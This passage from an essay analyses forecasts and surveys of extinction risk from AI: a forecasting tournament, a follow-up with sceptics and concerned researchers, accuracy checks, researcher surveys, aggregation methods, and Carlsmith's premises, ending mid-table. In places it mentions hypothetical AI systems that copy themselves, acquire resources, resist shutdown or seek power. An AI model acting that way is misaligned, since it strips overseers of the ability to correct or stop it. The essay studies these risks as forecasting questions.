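The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on the climate, and 15 studied long-run threats to humanity in general. The organisers contacted research groups, university departments and companies, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the best qualified from several hundred applicants. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described forecasts over periods from under three years to more than 30, with written explanations meant to persuade others.

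These volunteers were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction from AI is common. The AI experts' median estimate may therefore be higher than that of AI researchers in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts before the organisers mixed the two groups. Finally, they read summaries of other teams' arguments. The organisers awarded prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A drawback of this order was that the two groups met only after months of work, and some participants later said that many people had stopped putting in much effort by then.

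### Paying forecasters to predict each other

A prize for accuracy is little use when the answer won't be known until 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design. Two teams of people with good forecasting records answer the same questions, and each person's prize depends on how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

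But other outcomes are possible. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort outcomes by assuming that Anna always works hard, that the others know that someone does, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for extinction from AI, where careful people reach very different answers.

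The paper also gives a more general model. If a is the weight a forecaster gives to being right, and b the weight given to matching the others, the best answer is

forecast = (a × own estimate + b × expected average of the others) / (a + b).

A forecaster who has no reason to think the others will differ reports their own estimate. But someone who puts a risk at 1%, expects the others to average 5%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right will report 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a bias from people with strong records. Private information causes a similar problem, since forecasters do better by ignoring a fact that the other team won't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50,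 or about 0.5%.

A June 2021 experiment tested the method on ten questions, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, whose answers would be known within a month. It told 423 people that the most accurate forecasters would win money, 428 that the winners would be those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and 433 that a lottery would decide. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third, but the superforecasters were more accurate than all three. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of answers, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching superforecasters. The superforecasters' answers were therefore a good target on these questions, but nobody knows whether their forecasts of extinction by 2100 are too.

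Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. The reciprocal score depended on their predictions of these two groups' forecasts. The medians that people quote come from the participants' own forecasts, which the score rewarded only indirectly.

In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, and superforecasters scored better than experts. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may not reflect better judgment. The link between high scores and low risk estimates also has a simpler explanation than better judgment. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential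 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Anyone who assumes that other people think as they do will score badly if their own view is unusual, whether or not it is correct.

Predictions of opinion are also easy to mistake for probabilities of events. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, based on a later panel of AI experts. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, in which the institute presents the panel, records the correction.

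### The estimates and their spread

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. They counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, median | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 25th percentile | 0.25% | close to zero |
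| Extinction, 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

The groups' median estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about eight, but estimates vary more within each group. Among the AI experts, the 75th percentile is 48 times the 25th. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

The groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. If extinction requires a catastrophe first, the median forecasts imply that about 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction according to the experts, and about 18% according to the superforecasters. Dividing one median by another gives only an approximate share, but the two shares are close enough to show that the groups did not differ much about humanity's chances of surviving a catastrophe.

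The written explanations contain few calculations. Forecasters with low estimates argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in jungle villages, that humans would fight back, and that enthusiasts had previously expected human-level AI too soon. Those with high estimates pointed to the speed of recent progress, to engineered diseases, and to the pressure to put AI in charge of critical systems for efficiency.

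Four months of discussion barely changed the estimates. In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is plausible, but there is another possible explanation. Reasonable people who start with different expectations need new observations to bring them into agreement, and the discussion provided mostly arguments.

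### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to give more than 10%. They began their search for the concerned group with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the researchers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not represent opinion in general.

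Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

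| Median answers | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

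Persuasion explains little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. At the end, the sceptics' estimates still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

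The groups also agreed that powerful AI would very likely arrive by 2100. The study defined this as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The groups disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

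The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over 1,000 years, although this question covered a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

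An invented example helps explain such a small effect. A concerned person at 20% would move to 30% if METR found these abilities and to 10% if it did not. A sceptic at 1% would move to 1.5% or 0.5%. Both think the two results are equally likely. The gap between them would then be either 28.5 or 9.5 points, which averages to 19, the same as today. If two people agree on how likely a finding is, they cannot expect it to bring them closer.

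Now suppose the sceptic gives the finding only a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it came and 0.5% if it did not. The gap would then be 24.5 or 9.5 percentage points, with an average of 17 by the concerned person's odds and 11 by the sceptic's. So for a crux to reduce disagreement, the two sides have to make different near-term predictions about it. In the tournament, the experts and superforecasters had often agreed in their near-term predictions. The near-term questions that mattered most to one group tended to matter less to the other. Concerned participants cared most about progress in controlling AI, and sceptics about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power.

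### Checking the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. Three of the questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

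| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But rapid general progress in language models drove all four, so the true factor may not be much more than the 2 to 4 that each result gives alone. The olympiad forecasts could also be scored only because AI had already won gold; otherwise, the experts' median date of 2030 would still be untested.

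Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

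The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This undermines claims that better forecasters are either less or more worried about these risks. It is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to the long-run question, because accuracy was measured on 38 questions, many about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which distinguish poorly between good and bad forecasters. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

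### Newer forecasts were also too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
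| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
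| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers in late 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were already higher than most. The list is one writer's selection, not a systematic sample, but other observers report the same pattern. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, yet both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander adds that some experts deny that forecasters have any special difficulty with AI.

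Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a rapid rise to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so it would have been a mistake to infer a transformed economy even from a correct forecast of benchmark scores.

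### From faster progress to extinction

To see how these errors bear on extinction, it helps to split the estimate in two. If only very capable AI could cause extinction, then

P(extinction) = P(very capable AI in time) × P(extinction given such AI).

Errors about benchmarks mainly affect the first factor. A survey answered by 78 superforecasters after the tournament shows how much this factor mattered to them. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The median of the AI experts who answered, just over 20 people, rose from 2% to 6%. By their own answers, superforecasters who become convinced that such AI is coming should raise their estimates about fourfold, which would still leave them well below the experts.

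Changing their forecast for powerful AI could raise the estimate of an existential catastrophe even less for the sceptics in the follow-up. They already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, and raising this to 100% would increase their estimate by only about a ninth if the second factor stayed the same.

If AI arrives decades earlier than people expected, the risk it poses before 2100 might be higher, because governments and companies will have less time to prepare and the danger will have more years to materialise. People who misjudged the speed of AI may also have misjudged its effects, but that is a reason for wider uncertainty and does not by itself show whether to raise or lower the estimates. The olympiad and FrontierMath results provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would try to kill people in remote villages, or whether armies could stop it. The experts made smaller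 errors on AI progress, so their forecasts of when capable AI will arrive deserve somewhat more trust, but nobody has tested either group on what happens afterwards.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rests on the principle that a legitimate government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people and companies that lose by it, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody one. If the government acted on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to provide that explanation.

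Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters cannot justify a probability for existential risk from AI. They first consider the usual reference classes, which are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. This step is sound. The fate of large mammals after humans arrived may be a good reason to worry, but no one can defensibly turn it into a percentage for this century.

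They then look for a theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even good estimates would leave out whether people could control such an AI. This objection is also right about the total probability, although researchers can gather evidence about some of the steps, for instance by testing whether AI systems resist being shut down.

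That leaves subjective judgment. The AI experts' 75th percentile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th, even though the participants spent months trying to persuade each other. An ordinary track record cannot settle who is right, because it is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities, as the example of forecasters F and G showed. The accuracy check, which came after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, strengthens this part of their argument. But they go too far when they write that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. The participants clearly beat educated members of the public on the short-run questions, which is some reason to give their judgment more weight, though not to trust any particular figure.

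Reciprocal scoring does not justify the estimates either. The essay points out that the defence of this method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful where there is little evidence to find. Future participants can also easily coordinate on the published medians, so a narrower range of estimates in the next tournament may be due to participants having read about this one.

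Their argument that the estimates are probably too high is less convincing. They suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters, which is plausible. They also claim that the logarithmic score encourages uncertain forecasters to report numbers near the top of their range, because the penalty for wrongly forecasting zero is unlimited. According to a more accurate footnote in the essay, forecasters score best by reporting the average of their range. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%. This is well above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is the person's actual probability, not an exaggeration.

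They do not discuss whether the risk might be underestimated, because they argue that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a fair rule for deciding whether a restriction is justified, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

### Replies from forecasters and sceptics of the sceptics

Molly Hickman, who worked on the follow-up study and later moved to the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future. She said a number is clearer than a word such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use.

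Hickman imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. AI then helps someone carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance, so they raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, so they raise theirs only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 by itself adds 1 in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the person's original estimate of one in a million. This supports Hickman's main point, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely".

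Hickman also defends probabilities for events without a clear reference class by pointing to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave the invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators still predicted it would not happen. It began on 24 February. This is a good answer to the claim that unusual events can't be forecast, but the forecasters had advantages that anyone forecasting extinction by 2100 lacks. They could follow the crisis as it developed, the question resolved within months, and wars between neighbours have happened many times.

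Another reply accepts that the estimates are unreliable but argues that this undermines the essay's own conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in these claims either. The objection succeeds, because evidence too weak to distinguish 3% from 0.01% cannot justify acting as though the lower figure were true.

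The article *Big bang, low bar* makes the same point against a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering. It argues that when the stakes are this high, the bar for taking a warning seriously is low, and that dismissing the warning takes expertise the journal could not have had. This is a reason to investigate the danger, but it is harder to decide how much freedom or money to give up to reduce it.

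### Private belief and public grounds

A researcher who believes the risk is 10% may reasonably change careers because of it, and a donor may fund work on safety. They are spending their own time and money, so they don't have to justify their reasons to anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and don't object to companies using such forecasts. A government, however, has to justify its decisions to people who believe the risk is one in a million.

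How much justification a probability estimate needs depends on the policy it is used to support. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and officials think its costs are as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction. The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, which is true at the AI experts' median estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Since no evidence shows which group to trust, a government can't justify the measure just by citing the 3% estimate.

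A measure with the same benefit and a hundredth of the cost is worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%. Both medians are far above that, so the disagreement between the groups no longer affects whether the measure is worthwhile. One sceptic in the follow-up said a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. The tournament's organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both gave AI the largest share. Someone who thinks both medians are far too high could still object, but would need to argue that the risk is below 0.01%.

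Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on their essay wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. Tests for dangerous abilities could meet both conditions, because they also help prevent ordinary misuse. A long halt to AI development would fail the first, because it would be very costly if the risk turned out to be negligible. Officials considering a halt must therefore judge how large the risk is, and refusing to express that judgment as a number would not make it better supported.

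## Surveys of AI researchers on human extinction

The tournament took months of work from 169 volunteers. A survey takes much less work from each person, so it can reach thousands of AI researchers, including many who have never studied extinction. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. This result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher could favour that policy while putting the chance at 1% or 30%, or while worrying mainly about jobs.

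The best-known probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### What AI Impacts asked

In 2023 AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked roughly half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered this question, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

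The question has no end date. It also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the median answer of 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

Other respondents got different wordings. When AI Impacts limited the question to the next 100 years, the median was still 5%. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. That is odd, because extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. One likely reason is that people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. Mentioning loss of control may also have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

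According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent who completed the survey also answered a separate question about extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction, and the median answer was also 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the finding holds up across wordings. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 48% in the 2022 survey. The finding does hold up as a finding about opinion, but people can give stable answers to a question without having any way to know the answer.

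Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of the technology itself. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. Since wording can shift researchers' forecasts of their own technology by 69 years, nobody should expect their estimates of its effect on human survival to be precise.

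### Questions that only look alike

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named a threat to human existence. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a sign that the field isn't very concerned about extinction. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are compatible because this one measures which problem comes to mind first, while the other measures how likely people say a particular problem is when asked about it.

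A survey can also produce a higher figure by asking about a lesser harm. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts that the university's researchers ran with a group at MIT. The experts judged each risk under two scenarios, as MIT Sloan explains. For 2025 to 2030, if business continues as usual, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information, according to a chart in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). These figures cover only a few years but are higher than the 5% median from AI Impacts, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

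### Who answered

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey in 2023, and about 15% responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a disaster (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' concern. Some worried researchers may also have declined, for instance because they thought the survey was a waste of time, but Dietterich's reason seems more likely to affect the result.

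Non-response could change the survey's result a good deal, but only an extreme bias would make concern about extinction rare in the field. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant noted that the biggest known differences in response rates were modest. Academics, for example, were about 1.5 times as likely to answer as people in industry. Suppose 40% of respondents are concerned about extinction. If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 31%. If they were 1.5 times less likely, it would be 50%. Even if they were three times as likely, it would be about 18%.

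Selection is a more serious problem in smaller surveys. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had given them memos by central figures in the same circle before polling them. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence of what people outside it think.

Better sampling would make all these surveys more representative without making the average researcher better at judging the risk of extinction. People who publish on machine learning know how AI systems work and how quickly they have improved, but they have no special knowledge of how armies, governments and food supplies would hold up in a disaster.

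### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. Their mean is 11.2% and their median is 1%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 1% becomes about 0.01. The analyst then multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability, which here is about 0.9%.

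A newspaper could therefore accurately summarize the same five answers by reporting either that experts see a 1 in 9 chance of extinction or that they see a chance of less than 1 in 100. A change in one person's answer would also affect each method's result differently.

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 19.2% | 1% | 1.3% |
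| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 0.01% becomes 0% | 11.2% | 1% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean hardly depends on whether the most sceptical expert answers 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but the geometric mean of odds depends heavily on it. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answer.

The right method depends on why the experts differ. If an official thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the correct probability, the official should use the mean, by the law of total probability. If all five are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of odds is better because it lets such errors cancel. The median is a safe choice when some people may have misread the question. For extinction from AI, nobody knows which description fits. The experts may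 hold different theories, in which case showing the whole range, as Morgan advises, avoids presenting an average that none of them believes.

The AI Impacts answers show the same effect on a large scale, with a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The lower half of respondents gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, and the upper half contributes at least 13.7. The most worried 5% of respondents gave 70% or more and contribute at least 3.5 points, more than the entire lower half.

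An analyst would have to replace respondents' answers of 0% (odds of zero) and 100% (infinite odds) with less extreme ones before calculating the geometric mean of odds. About one respondent in 20 gave 0%, and replacing those zeros with one in a million instead of one in 1,000 would lower the combined odds by a factor of about 1.4.

A large sample can make such a figure look more certain than it is. With 1,321 answers and the standard deviation of 23 percentage points that Kauk reports, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 15% to 17.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of researchers like those who answered, and the same answers would produce it even if every respondent had guessed.

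Kauk's main experiment is an extreme case of this problem. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and half of them answered 10% or less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their mean was 10.2%. If the models were independent experts, the 95% interval for that mean would extend less than a percentage point either side. But they were trained on much of the same text, which probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk therefore treats the answers as a record of what AI systems output, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical answer rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Better understanding or differences in training could explain this, and the experiment can't distinguish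 between them.

### Why the list stays open

Even a better survey would not show what the researchers' estimates are based on. Researchers could support such an estimate by building a risk model for extinction from AI, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. But there is a general argument that no such model could justify an upper limit on the risk.

An analyst who claims that the total is at most 1%, for example, needs a reason to think that the unlisted term in the completeness equation is small. Engineers have two such reasons for a reactor, since they can inspect the finished plant and have thousands of reactor-years of experience with similar ones.

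Neither reason holds for AI over the coming decades. A list of what a chatbot might do leaves out what the same system could do once it can make purchases, run a laboratory or direct a thousand copies of itself. New capabilities lead to uses that people think of only after they have the system, and to behaviours that its developers did not intend. They also prompt new responses from others, as when an army automates its defences because it fears that a rival has done so. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that in nuclear power and aerospace, people can specify the ways a system may fail and set bounds on them, but that general-purpose AI operates in environments too open for that.

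Past experience is little help in estimating this risk because AI systems keep changing. Suppose AI companies have released ten generations of systems without a catastrophe. If each generation counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, that the next will cause one. That is a very weak limit on the risk, and it assumes that the next generation is no more dangerous than the last ten, even though each new generation is built to do things the earlier ones couldn't.

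AI systems that design their successors would make the problem worse. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers do not yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of this process. Without them, researchers have no basis for deciding which capabilities to put on the list, let alone how probable each one is.

Adding up experts' probabilities for the listed scenarios does not justify any upper limit on the total probability, however carefully they estimate each one. This reasoning also doesn't show how large the total is.

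One possible solution is to list broad categories instead of particular scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that adapts reactor-style risk assessment to AI. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the actions it can take and the areas of life it could affect, and trace how harm might pass from one to another. Almost any new danger would fall under one of these headings, so assessors are less likely to overlook it than if they had started from a few familiar attacks. But a heading like "capabilities", like "human error" in a reactor study, is complete only in the sense that future entries would fit under it. Assessors can't tell from the heading how many entries there will be or how dangerous they are.

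### Judging the total without a list

An expert can reply that people often predict an outcome without listing the ways it might happen. A chess beginner will almost certainly lose to a world champion, although the beginner can't say which moves will lead to the loss. Similarly, someone might judge that humans would probably lose a conflict with much more capable AI, whatever form the conflict took.

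The chess analogy is a good reply to the claim that every probability needs a list of scenarios. But the chess prediction rests on thousands of games between strong and weak players, and on ratings that predict the results well. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humans and more capable AI. It is also unclear whether there would be a contest at all, since that depends on how developers train the systems and what the systems end up pursuing. Without a list of scenarios or a record of contests, a critic can examine only the expert's judgment.

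Published estimates vary widely. Scribner's collection of personal figures includes 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026 and said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The figures are not all comparable, because some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

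Forecasters' accuracy on questions that can be checked lends a little support to their direct judgments about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. People who worry about extinction can evidently judge near-term progress well, so they shouldn't be dismissed as enthusiasts who always expect too much. But their accuracy, like accuracy on the tournament's benchmark questions, bears mainly on how soon powerful AI will arrive.

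### Reactor lists were incomplete too

The same argument would have counted against the Reactor Safety Study, which was useful even though it left out fires and failing pump seals. An incomplete model of AI risk could likewise help people rank safeguards, or notice that two of them depend on the same AI system.

The comparison fails for estimates of the total risk. Reactor analysts gradually filled the gaps in their lists because the plants stayed much the same while they worked. Suppose a study starts with eight important routes missing, and analysts find half of the missing ones every year. If the system doesn't change, only one is missing after three years. If new capabilities add eight more each year, 12 are missing after one year, 14 after two and 15 after three, and the number approaches 16. The number of missing routes grows in the second case even though the analysts are just as good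 and find more routes every year.

AI development need not be that unfavourable. Analysts could catch up if progress slowed or companies kept the same system in use for decades. The lack of an upper limit depends on how quickly the technology changes, so slower change would weaken the argument.

### Unlisted dangers and unlisted defences

The argument from open-ended inputs does not support treating extinction risk as negligible, as some people who find the extinction estimates unfounded do. Low estimates most need a complete list of scenarios. To justify a total of 0.01%, an analyst has to show that all unlisted scenarios together contribute less than 0.01%, which nobody can do when new kinds of input keep appearing.

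A high estimate is easier to justify than a low one, because an analyst needs only one route to extinction with a well-supported probability of 5% to show that the risk is at least 5%. But no route to extinction from AI has a probability that well supported. Even the routes that researchers describe in most detail depend on guesses about what goals future AI systems will have and how well people will be able to stop them.

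New capabilities also add defences. For example, an AI system that designs drugs can help against an engineered disease. As with the cyberattack models, unlisted defences can make the sum for the listed scenarios too high. Openness therefore makes the total more uncertain in both directions, and it gives little support to any particular estimate, including a high one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

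In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to make the estimate more systematic. He split one argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave a probability for each, assuming the previous ones were true. The argument concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

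| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
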